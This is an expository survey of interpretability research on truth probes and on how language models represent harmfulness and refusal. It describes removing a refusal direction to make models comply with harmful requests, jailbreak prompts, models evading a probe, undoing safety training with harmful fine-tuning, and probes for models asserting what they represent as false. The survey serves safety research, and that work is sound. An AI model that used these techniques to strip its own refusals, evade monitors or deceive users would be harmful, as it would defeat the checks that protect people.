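Researchers can label only statements that they can check, so a probe trained on those labels depends on what people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search, which uses logical consistency instead of labels.

1. Answer every question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations.
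2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", so that the answer word itself no longer separates them.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives the "Yes" and "No" versions the scores p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising the sum of a consistency term and a confidence term.
4. Answer "yes" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

The two terms of the loss work like this for the question about cats:

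| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term, (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² | Confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but noncommittal, and scores of 0.9 and 0.9 rate both answers as true. The top and bottom rows have the same loss, although only one of them classifies cats as mammals. The loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test set.

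The method was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since correctly answered questions in the same position had much the same effect. The result could also mean that the model still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

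### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would satisfy their consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question contains the letter "z" and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then

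(1 − h − (1 − h))² = 0

and the confidence term is also 0, because one of the two scores is always 0. A probe that answers "yes" to exactly the questions with a "z" has the lowest possible loss.

They also proved that one can flip any probe's answers to any set of questions without changing the loss, by replacing both scores on each of those questions with 1 minus their value. This holds once the confidence term has been corrected for a bias towards low scores. Consistency therefore doesn't limit which answers the probe gives.

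The proofs establish that such probes exist, but a linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what contrast-consistent search finds in practice, mainly in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In one experiment they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The method's accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%. In a substantial number of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting points, it identified the added word perfectly.

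A more realistic test used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies and included her opinion of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues caution that such a probe may not represent anyone's beliefs. It could just detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the proposed answer.

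That explanation fits less well when Alice has not yet given an opinion. In another prompt, Alice classified texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The probe had to classify a new text before Alice did. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

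A probe fitted with labels did well in all these experiments, so the information about the right answer was still present. The unlabelled search found whatever was most prominent instead. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages does not prevent this, because it removes only the most prominent difference between the paired prompts, their wording. The next most prominent difference remains, and it may not be knowledge either.

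Burns has suggested that a model will contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Labels help to exclude Alice, but labels on settled facts fit the model's own view and the view of any well-informed character equally well.

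### When a reading counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model's being trained to predict the next word does not rule out its having beliefs. They say critics who think it does are confusing a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas. Ravfogel and colleagues' network is a small example, since it separates true from false only because doing so improves its predictions.

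Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to varying degrees.

| Condition | What it requires | How probing studies test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | Almost always, with held-out statements |
| Coherence | Readings respect logic and survive rewording | Often with "not", "and" and "or", less often with paraphrases |
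| Uniformity | One way of reading the representation works across subjects | With transfer between datasets |
| Use | The model draws on the representation to decide what to write | With steering, usually on a narrow task |

Accuracy alone cannot show that a probe tracks truth rather than something that resembles it. Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, and a coherent reading should reflect that. Probes that failed on sentences with "not" failed this test. But coherence doesn't rule out every alternative either, since "most Westerners believe this" is also roughly coherent. Uniformity, which means tracking truth in the same way across subjects, is partly a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for every subject, but then nobody could read its beliefs on a new one.

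Use is the hardest condition to test, because the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is doing. A liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does. Marks and Tegmark's work on Llama 2 touches on all four conditions, but it tests use only in the choice between the labels TRUE and FALSE. Burns and colleagues tested accuracy and transfer and built one kind of coherence into their loss, but they did not steer the models.

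Even if a direction met all four conditions, it would still be unclear whose belief it represents. A direction that only marked reliable text could meet them too. It would be accurate on settled facts, rarely rate both a statement and its negation as true, and apply to any subject. The steering of Llama 3 suggests that the model would also use it. A better test of use would be to ask the model for a convincing lie, because the model has to draw on the right answer in some form to avoid it. If altering the direction's truth reading for the right answer changed which lie the model told, that would be hard to explain if the direction only marked reliable text.

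Herrmann and Levinstein consider whether some beliefs should be required to stay stable within a conversation, but leave the question open. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed pre-written conversations through Google's Gemma, including one about whether a model is conscious, and measured how factual it rated answers to various questions as each conversation progressed. The readings for general questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the conversation's topic changed dramatically. The change was visible from about a third of the way through the layers, which was also where factuality first became readable. A general loss of trust in the text should have affected both kinds of question. The pattern looks more like the viewpoint of a character in the conversation who agrees with the model on general facts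 such as geography but describes itself differently.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

A model that asserts a statement a probe classifies as false is not necessarily lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and distinguished three kinds. In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model on others. They reserved "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where both are confident and only the probe is right.

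Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three datasets and common on the third, CREAK, a collection of true and false assertions. On CREAK, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. GPT-J's accuracy was close to guessing, which may mean that the question was badly worded. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format throughout and thought better prompts probably existed. On the other two datasets, the probes' main advantage was better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

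The comparison also favours the probe, because it learns from many labelled examples while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and trailed it by 1.7 on the third. Averaging the scores of the probe and the model gave better accuracy than the probe alone in four of six cases. If the probe simply read what the model believed, and the output were a distorted report of that belief, adding the output would have helped little.

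### A sentence that every truth probe gets wrong

No direction can match truth for every sentence in English. Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* adapts Alfred Tarski's proof that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences. An example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument applies to any probe that English can describe, linear or not.

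Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps only a little. "This sentence is not true" can consistently receive a score of 0.5, the solution to x = 1 − x. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because a score below 0.5 would make it true and any other score would make it false.

Jansma tested paradoxical sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe had been fitted to 120 statements and was correct on 94% of 36 new ones, but its scores for the paradoxical sentences followed no sensible pattern. Self-reference alone was not the problem, because the probe handled "This sentence is written in English" accurately.

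The argument guarantees an error on sentences about the probe's own output, but it implies nothing about ordinary statements, such as those about cities, chromosomes or train times. Jansma still considers truth probes useful, and points out that similar results have not seriously hindered mathematics. The argument also doesn't apply to a probe for belief. If a direction tracks what a model believes, a wrong reading on Jansma's sentence may just reflect a false belief.

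## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Chat models refuse harmful requests, so harm might seem easier to locate inside them than truth. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controlled refusal. They computed it as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions, read just before the reply began. Removing the direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues chose the direction by checking that removing it stopped refusals, instead of relying on how well it separated the examples. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) treats this method as a standard for other work.

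Later studies found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several that affect refusal independently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted directions to 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals due to a missing capability or a vague request, and found that the directions differed. However, steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing both refusals overall and refusals of harmless requests.

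Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Chat models normally refuse the harmful requests and accept the harmless ones, so the direction could equally represent harmfulness or the fact that the model is about to refuse. Researchers often assumed it represented harmfulness, partly because the requests were labeled that way, and used an activation's similarity to it to predict whether a request was harmful.

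### Two places to read a request

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at two different tokens. A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. When Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out, models refused far fewer harmful instructions, although the tokens contain no information about the request. This suggested that the decision to refuse often forms at these tokens, after the model has read the whole instruction.

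They therefore compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the full prompt. At each position they found the centre of two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They could then measure which cluster any other request was closer to:

s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

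A positive score means that the activation h is closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests than to the cluster of accepted harmless ones. Because the clusters differ in both harmfulness and refusal, we need other requests to tell which property separates them. We can use requests that the model handled wrongly, which are either harmful but accepted or harmless but refused.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
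|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of requests group by whether the requests are harmful, but by the end of the prompt they group by whether the model is about to refuse. In this experiment, Zhao and colleagues used only requests that made no attempt to trick the model.

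The clearest examples of a model refusing a request without judging it harmful are its refusals of harmless requests. When asked how to kill the lights in a room, the 7B chat version of Llama 2 apologised that it could not explain how to harm "any living thing, including lights in a room". For the requests of this kind that Zhao and colleagues collected, the activations at the end of the instruction were closer to those for ordinary harmless requests than to those for harmful ones, so the model had the information it needed to answer.

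Zhao and colleagues considered another explanation, that the model might judge harmfulness at both positions but get it wrong at the second. The clusters at the end of the prompt would then still reflect harmfulness. The clusters alone can't rule this out, so the researchers also steered the model.

For the steering they needed two directions:

v(harm) = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), at the end of the instruction

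v(refusal) = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), at the end of the prompt

In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. The formulas for the two directions use the same labels. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted both directions to the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changed only the token at which they read the activations. A direction's meaning can therefore depend as much on where researchers read the activations as on the labels.

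How similar the two directions are also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B they are most alike around layer 12 and become less similar in the late layers, while in Qwen 2.5 7B they stay nearly perpendicular through most of the network.

### Asking about harm while steering

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it. This is expected if the model refuses requests because it judges them harmful, but it means that refusals can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse would produce different answers. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

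| The user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model treat a cake as dangerous, and subtracting it made the model treat a bomb as safe. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" in both cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model interprets the request, while the refusal direction directly triggers words of refusal.

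In a replication on other models, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction influences the judgement, but most replies stayed the same, so the models must also use information that the direction doesn't contain. In GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the average readings for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart, and the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.16.

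The test gives more convincing evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. "No" is the correct answer for a cake, but the refusal direction also makes "No" more likely, so an unchanged "No" doesn't establish that the model still considers the cake harmless. For the bomb, the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would better test whether the refusal direction changes the model's judgement of harm.

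In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader argued that a direction that produces "No" may not represent refusal in the full sense, because answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the effect may be shallow and that the direction's name mainly describes what it does. The researcher expected that, without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes reply with something like "No".

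### Changing the refusals and keeping the judgement

If judging a request harmful is separate from refusing it, training should be able to change one without the other. Zhao and colleagues tested models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The models now complied, but the harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction remained largely unchanged. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use the direction after further training. However, the fine-tuning rewarded only compliance, which a model can learn while still representing the request as harmful.

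According to the project page, the model's "beliefs" about refusal, meaning which cluster its activations fell into, also changed little. That is harder to reconcile with the finding that activations at the end of the prompt cluster by whether the model refuses. The fine-tuning may have changed how later computations use these activations, or the clusters may match behaviour less closely after this kind of training.

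A harmfulness reading that doesn't depend on refusals could also serve as a safety filter. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. Across several kinds of test, it performed comparably to or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content. Some prompts written to get around a model's refusals lower the refusal reading but leave the harmfulness reading high. On one class of these prompts, Latent Guard was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that the model had refused.

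Latent Guard needs no second model because it uses activations that the chat model already computes. However, its 75% accuracy comes from a class of prompts on which Llama Guard 3 did especially badly, and it still missed one harmful prompt in four. Accuracy on selected test cases is also weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary use, where almost every request is harmless and even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms.

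### What a reward for refusing strengthens

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by giving it harmful requests and rewarding refusals. They hope this strengthens the link between recognising harm and refusing, but the reward depends only on the refusal.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and a model earns a point for each harmful request it refuses and each harmless one it answers. If 950 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones contain an alarming word such as "kill", a model that refuses whenever it sees such a word earns 950 + 980 = 1,930 points out of 2,000. Using its own judgement of harm could add at most 70 points. If the training set had no harmless requests, the model could earn every point by refusing everything.

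Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that fine-tuning on repetitive safety data, which pairs unsafe prompts with standard refusals, often makes models refuse harmless requests. If the harmfulness reading is still correct for these requests, as Zhao and colleagues found for the refused harmless requests they examined, the training has made the model more likely to refuse without changing its judgement of what is harmful.

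Refusal rates alone won't show a developer why a model mishandles harmful requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes two possible faults. The model may no longer represent the harm, in which case it needs more or better safety data. Or it may represent the harm correctly but fail to act on it, in which case the connection between the representation and the refusal needs repair. The researchers tried to tell these faults apart with a probe transferred from other data, but withdrew the attempt because the probe was not reliable enough.

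Zhao and colleagues suggest that the same separation might help explain emergent misalignment. They found that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of harm, while harmfulness directions vary more. Fine-tuning that weakens refusal in one category could therefore weaken it in all of them. They did not test this, but they called for training methods that work directly on the harmfulness representation.

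### Training the two readings together

In July 2026, Chua and colleagues published HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), a method that fine-tunes a model so that its harmfulness and refusal readings rise together on harmful requests and stay low on harmless ones.

It uses four directions. Two are the directions at the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt. The other two come from the first 32 tokens of the model's reply, averaged together. To fit them, Chua and colleagues collected refusals of harmful requests, harmful replies (which they obtained by removing the refusal direction) and ordinary helpful replies:

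v(harm in reply) = μ(harmful replies) − μ(helpful replies)

v(refusal in reply) = μ(refusals) − μ(harmful replies)

These comparisons are better controlled than those made at the prompt. The model complies in both harmful and helpful replies, so refusal can't explain the difference between them. Refusals and harmful replies both respond to harmful requests, so the request's harmfulness can't explain how those two differ. Readings along these directions showed that a model often registers harmful content while writing it, even when it had not registered harm in the request. By then the reply has usually gone too far to become a refusal.

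HARC measures each reading as the cosine between an activation and the relevant direction. Let p(harm) and p(refusal) be the readings for a request, and let m be a margin that the readings should reach. The loss for a harmful request is

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

and for a harmless request it is

max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refusal)).

With an illustrative margin of 0.5, the loss works as follows.

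| Request | p(harm) | p(refusal) | Loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful; the model registers it but accepts | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Raises the refusal reading |
| Harmful; the model doesn't register it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Raises both readings |
| Harmless; the model refuses | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Lowers the refusal reading |

The same kind of loss applies to the readings from the reply. The objective has two other terms. One keeps the model's replies to harmless requests close to the original model's, and Chua and colleagues gave it the most weight. The other trains the model on written refusals of harmful requests, as ordinary refusal training does.

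Despite the method's name, the loss doesn't compare the two readings. Training moves each one towards the value set by the dataset's label, regardless of the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises only indirectly, over many updates. The model could therefore learn to produce both readings from the same features of the request, without the judgement of harm causing the refusal.

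Every 200 steps, HARC refits the directions and blends 30% of each new direction with 70% of the old one. This makes it harder for the model to evade detection by crossing a fixed boundary, as the models in the fajita experiment did. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* found that harmfulness remained linearly readable after such evasion, so a refitted direction can still detect it.

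### Fewer successful attacks without more refusals

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used another model to measure how often four kinds of attack obtained harmful answers. XSTest and CoCoNot measured how often the models refused harmless requests, and the last column gives the average score on five tests of general ability. Plain refusal training used the same requests and refusals as HARC. RepBend is an earlier method that also reshapes activations during training.

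| Model and training | Successful attacks | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on CoCoNot | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 0.668 |
| Llama, plain refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 0.647 |
| Llama, RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 80.5% | 0.551 |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 0.670 |
| Qwen, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 0.714 |
| Qwen, plain refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 0.630 |
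| Qwen, RepBend | 1.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.462 |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 0.717 |

Plain refusal training made attacks much less successful but more than doubled refusals of harmless requests, as one would expect if it strengthened refusal in general. RepBend's version of Qwen stopped almost every attack, but it also refused every harmless request, so its attack score alone is misleading. HARC blocked more attacks than plain refusal training, and in most cases its models refused fewer harmless requests than the original models did.

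It is less clear how much of this is due to the coupling. Unlike plain refusal training, HARC also has a term that keeps replies to harmless requests close to the original model's, which alone could prevent many unnecessary refusals. But Chua and colleagues also tested versions of HARC that coupled the readings only at the prompt or only in the reply. These versions reduced harmful answers about as much as the full method but refused more harmless requests, so the choice of directions probably helps somewhat.

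HARC training also made the harmfulness and refusal directions at the prompt much more alike, both in the trained layers and in later ones. This is the intended result, but it could make the harmfulness reading less useful as a monitor. Latent Guard can detect an unnecessary refusal because the harmfulness and refusal readings differ. If they always match, a harmless request that the model refuses will also look harmful.

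Combining HARC with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, had different effects on Llama and Qwen. In Llama, it reduced the rate of successful attacks to 1.5% but raised refusals on CoCoNot to 19.5%. In Qwen, it raised the rate of successful attacks from 13.3% to 26.0%. Someone who can change the weights can also undo HARC by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues attribute this to HARC making only a small change to the model, which is also why it does so little damage to general ability. The connection between judgement and refusal thus seems easier to break than the judgement itself, which survived similar fine-tuning in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

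### Harm or the contents of a safety dataset

Even a harm direction that is separate from refusal may not match what people mean by harm. Chua and colleagues built their prompt directions using harmful requests from AdvBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as topic or phrasing, can become part of the direction. The requests are also labeled by their text alone, whereas harm often depends on the circumstances. For example, "How do I open this lock?" is harmless from a homeowner but harmful from a burglar.

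An analysis posted on an online forum in 2026 tested whether a refusal direction responds to content or to grammar. It fitted the direction to pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course" in nine models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B. It then measured how far 80 short texts lay along the direction. The texts came in 20 sets of four. One set had these contents:

| | Harmful | Neutral |
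|---|---|---|
| Request | An order to write bomb-making instructions | The same order, but for candles |
| Statement | A remark that household chemicals are enough to build a bomb | A matching remark about candles and household materials |

A text's score depended much more on whether it was a request or a statement than on whether it was harmful. The first effect was large in all nine models, and the second was statistically significant in only five. The usual measure of effect size (partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside) averaged 0.638 for grammatical form and 0.083 for harmfulness. Harmful texts also tended to score lower than harmless ones, the opposite of what a harm direction should show. In Llama 3.1 8B, the request about a bomb scored 0.944 and the one about a candle scored 0.957. Base models, which rarely refuse anything, ranked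 a standard set of harmful requests almost exactly as chat models did, so the direction probably reflects something models learn in pretraining.

The forum analysis is good evidence that a direction labeled "refusal" can mostly track the form of a sentence. It is weaker evidence about the direction Arditi and colleagues found, because they compared whole requests, while the forum analysis compared stock phrases. Most safety datasets contain only requests, so a direction that distinguishes requests from statements would not separate their harmful examples from their harmless ones.

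The author also tried to isolate content by fitting a direction to the differences within pairs such as "make a bomb" and "make a candle". Grammar still explained far more of the variation than content did (0.613 against 0.006), which the author took as a sign that models may not encode harmfulness linearly. But the direction was the first principal component of the differences, the axis along which they vary most. The standard computation first subtracts the average difference, which would remove any component of harm that all the pairs share, whereas using the difference in means as the direction would have kept it.

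Zhao and colleagues' results give some reason to think that their direction is closer to the human concept. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, as in the question about the lights, but the reading at the end of the instruction still grouped them with other harmless requests. In the steering test, the researchers also asked the model about harm in ordinary words, and steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer. The direction must therefore have some connection to how the model uses the word "harm". But that use may come from safety training on similar datasets, so the test can't fully separate the concept from the category.

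The information that a model's refusals depend on may be different again. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two of them, though only one of these results came from intervening on the model. In a third model, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and the fourth could not be classified either way. A trainer who coupled refusal to a harm direction would reinforce an existing connection in some models and create a new one in others.

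Chua and colleagues found that the category largely missed some harmful requests. One kind of attack remained the hardest to stop in both models because its requests barely registered along either prompt direction, which gave HARC little to strengthen, though a person could still recognise the harm. The researchers suggest including such requests among the examples used to fit the directions. This would extend the category to cover them, but its boundary would still depend on which examples were included.

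## One concept of harm or many

A trainer rewarding a model for recognising harm has to decide how many kinds of harm the examples should cover. If racial hate, scams, weapons and privacy violations share one internal representation, strengthening it on requests about weapons should also help the model recognise privacy violations. If each has its own, training may not improve recognition of the kinds left out. Studies have found a single dominant direction, several related directions and a small set of shared weights.

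### Fifty-five probes and one dominant direction

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) fitted 55 linear probes to Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm in a collection of harmful questions. Each probe learned to separate ten questions of its kind from ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The probes took as input the output of the model's attention heads at every token. Their average accuracy on held-out data was 0.90, but the held-out data for each probe was only about two prompts, a tenth of its total.

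To find out how many directions the probes' 55 weight vectors need, Shah and colleagues stacked them into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ₅₅. These measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the one that captures most. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

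With τ = 0.95, the rank was 1 in every layer but one, so a single direction captured at least 95% of the total in those layers. If the 55 vectors had been equally long and at right angles to one another, one direction would have captured less than 2%, and reaching 95% would have taken 53 directions.

Shah and colleagues then removed these directions in five layers while the model answered 100 harmful prompts. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether the answers were safe, and exam questions to measure usefulness. They repeated the test on Qwen2 7B.

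| Directions removed | Llama, safe answers | Llama, exam accuracy | Qwen, safe answers | Qwen, exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| All 55 | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |
| Dominant direction only | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |

Removal changed at most two answers in a hundred, but steering had a larger effect. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the dominant direction made all of Llama's answers safe, though only 11 had been unsafe before, and slightly lowered its exam accuracy. Against an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt until the model complies, steering cut the success rate from 94% to 50% in Llama but left it at 100% in Qwen.

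It is unclear whether subtracting the dominant direction pushed activations towards harm or away from it, because the computation that finds the direction doesn't fix its sign. Zhao and colleagues had made a model refuse by pushing its activations towards harm. Llama's answers may therefore have become safer because the steering made it represent the requests as more harmful.

### What else could produce a single direction

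A low rank shows that the probes resemble each other, but not that harm is what they have in common. Suppose each probe is w = s + d, where s is the same for all 55 and d is specific to one kind of harm. If the specific parts are equally long and at right angles to s and to each other, the dominant direction captures

(55|s|² + |d|²) / (55|s|² + 55|d|²)

of the total. When s is five times as long as d, this comes to 1,376/1,430, or 0.96. The rank is then 1 even though every kind of harm also has a direction of its own.

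The shared part s could be harm but, as with HARC's directions, it could also be another difference between the two collections, such as tone, length or the use of questions. All the probes used the same harmless baseline, so any peculiarity of those few prompts would also affect every vector. A check could fit 55 probes to harmless subjects, such as gardening and chess, using similar questions and the same baseline. If their rank were also 1, the original result would be little evidence about harm.

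Shah and colleagues did not run this control, but some of their other results suggest that the probes picked up more than harm. When they combined the probes to separate a new set of harmful requests from school maths problems, which differ in almost every respect, accuracy averaged only 0.65 across the layers, though it was higher in the middle ones. Probes also reacted to single words, giving a score of 0.92 to "weapon" in a sentence about a chef's kitchen tools and 0.85 to "threat" in a weather report. When the researchers grouped the 55 vectors by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance.

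The rank is also weak evidence of how many directions carry the information. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and fitted a second probe to what was left. The second probes were almost as accurate, averaging 0.87, and also lay mostly along a common direction. This probably explains why removing all 55 original directions had little effect on the answers.

### Harm directions over the course of training

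Probing an untrained network is a simple check, because the network has no concept of harm to find. A 2026 study compared 39 copies of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The copies ranged from the random starting weights to the finished chat model. The researchers fitted difference-in-means directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime, hate speech and privacy violations. For each kind, they used 1,000 harmful prompts and, like Shah and colleagues, took the harmless prompts from Alpaca.

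On new prompts from the same sources, the AUROC was already very high in the untrained model. Even random weights preserve some information about the words in a prompt, so the directions must have relied on which words appeared in each collection. The researchers tested this by rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary. For some categories, this lowered the AUROC in early copies of the model from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, the AUROC stayed near its maximum even in the untrained model, so the rewriting had left some other clue in place.

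A stricter test paired harmful requests with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. The untrained model scored close to chance, and scores mostly rose during training. But when the harmless versions were also paraphrased, so that their structure no longer matched, high scores reappeared early in training. Sentence structure alone can therefore make a direction appear to detect harm. The shared part of Shah and colleagues' probes could easily include such structural clues.

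The seven harm directions remained distinct. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed fairly close together, while discrimination and hate speech were further away and privacy was the clearest outlier. Fine-tuning the model as an assistant moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to a general harm direction fitted to all seven categories, but did not remove the differences. The researchers describe the result as a shared but structured space. Using Alpaca for every comparison probably made the directions look more alike, so the remaining differences are stronger evidence that the categories differ, though some may come from how people worded the prompts in each category.

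This arrangement was mostly in place after a few thousand training steps, but useful directions took longer to form. Directions fitted at steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked during pretraining but became less accurate after assistant training. Those fitted from about step 80,000 onward also worked on later copies, including the chat model. The directions changed most during the first stage of assistant training. Directions fitted after that stage steered the finished model much more strongly than those fitted late in pretraining, which had only a modest effect.

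Steering the finished model along the harm direction sometimes made it refuse almost everything, but steering it the opposite way lowered refusals only a little below their usual rate of 31%, so harm is probably only one of the things that make the model refuse.

### Harm that no straight line separates

All these methods would miss a concept that a model does not represent linearly. Suppose the activations for harmful requests lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for harmless requests at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Yet the product of the two coordinates separates the groups perfectly, because it is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones.

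*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that harm in real models is non-linear too. Its plot of activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B shows a curved boundary between harmless prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, for instance by asking it to play a character without rules. This is compatible with the success of linear probes on plain requests, because disguised requests may lie elsewhere among the activations. The plot is limited evidence, though, because it shows only the few axes along which the activations vary most, and groups that overlap there may be linearly separable in the full space.

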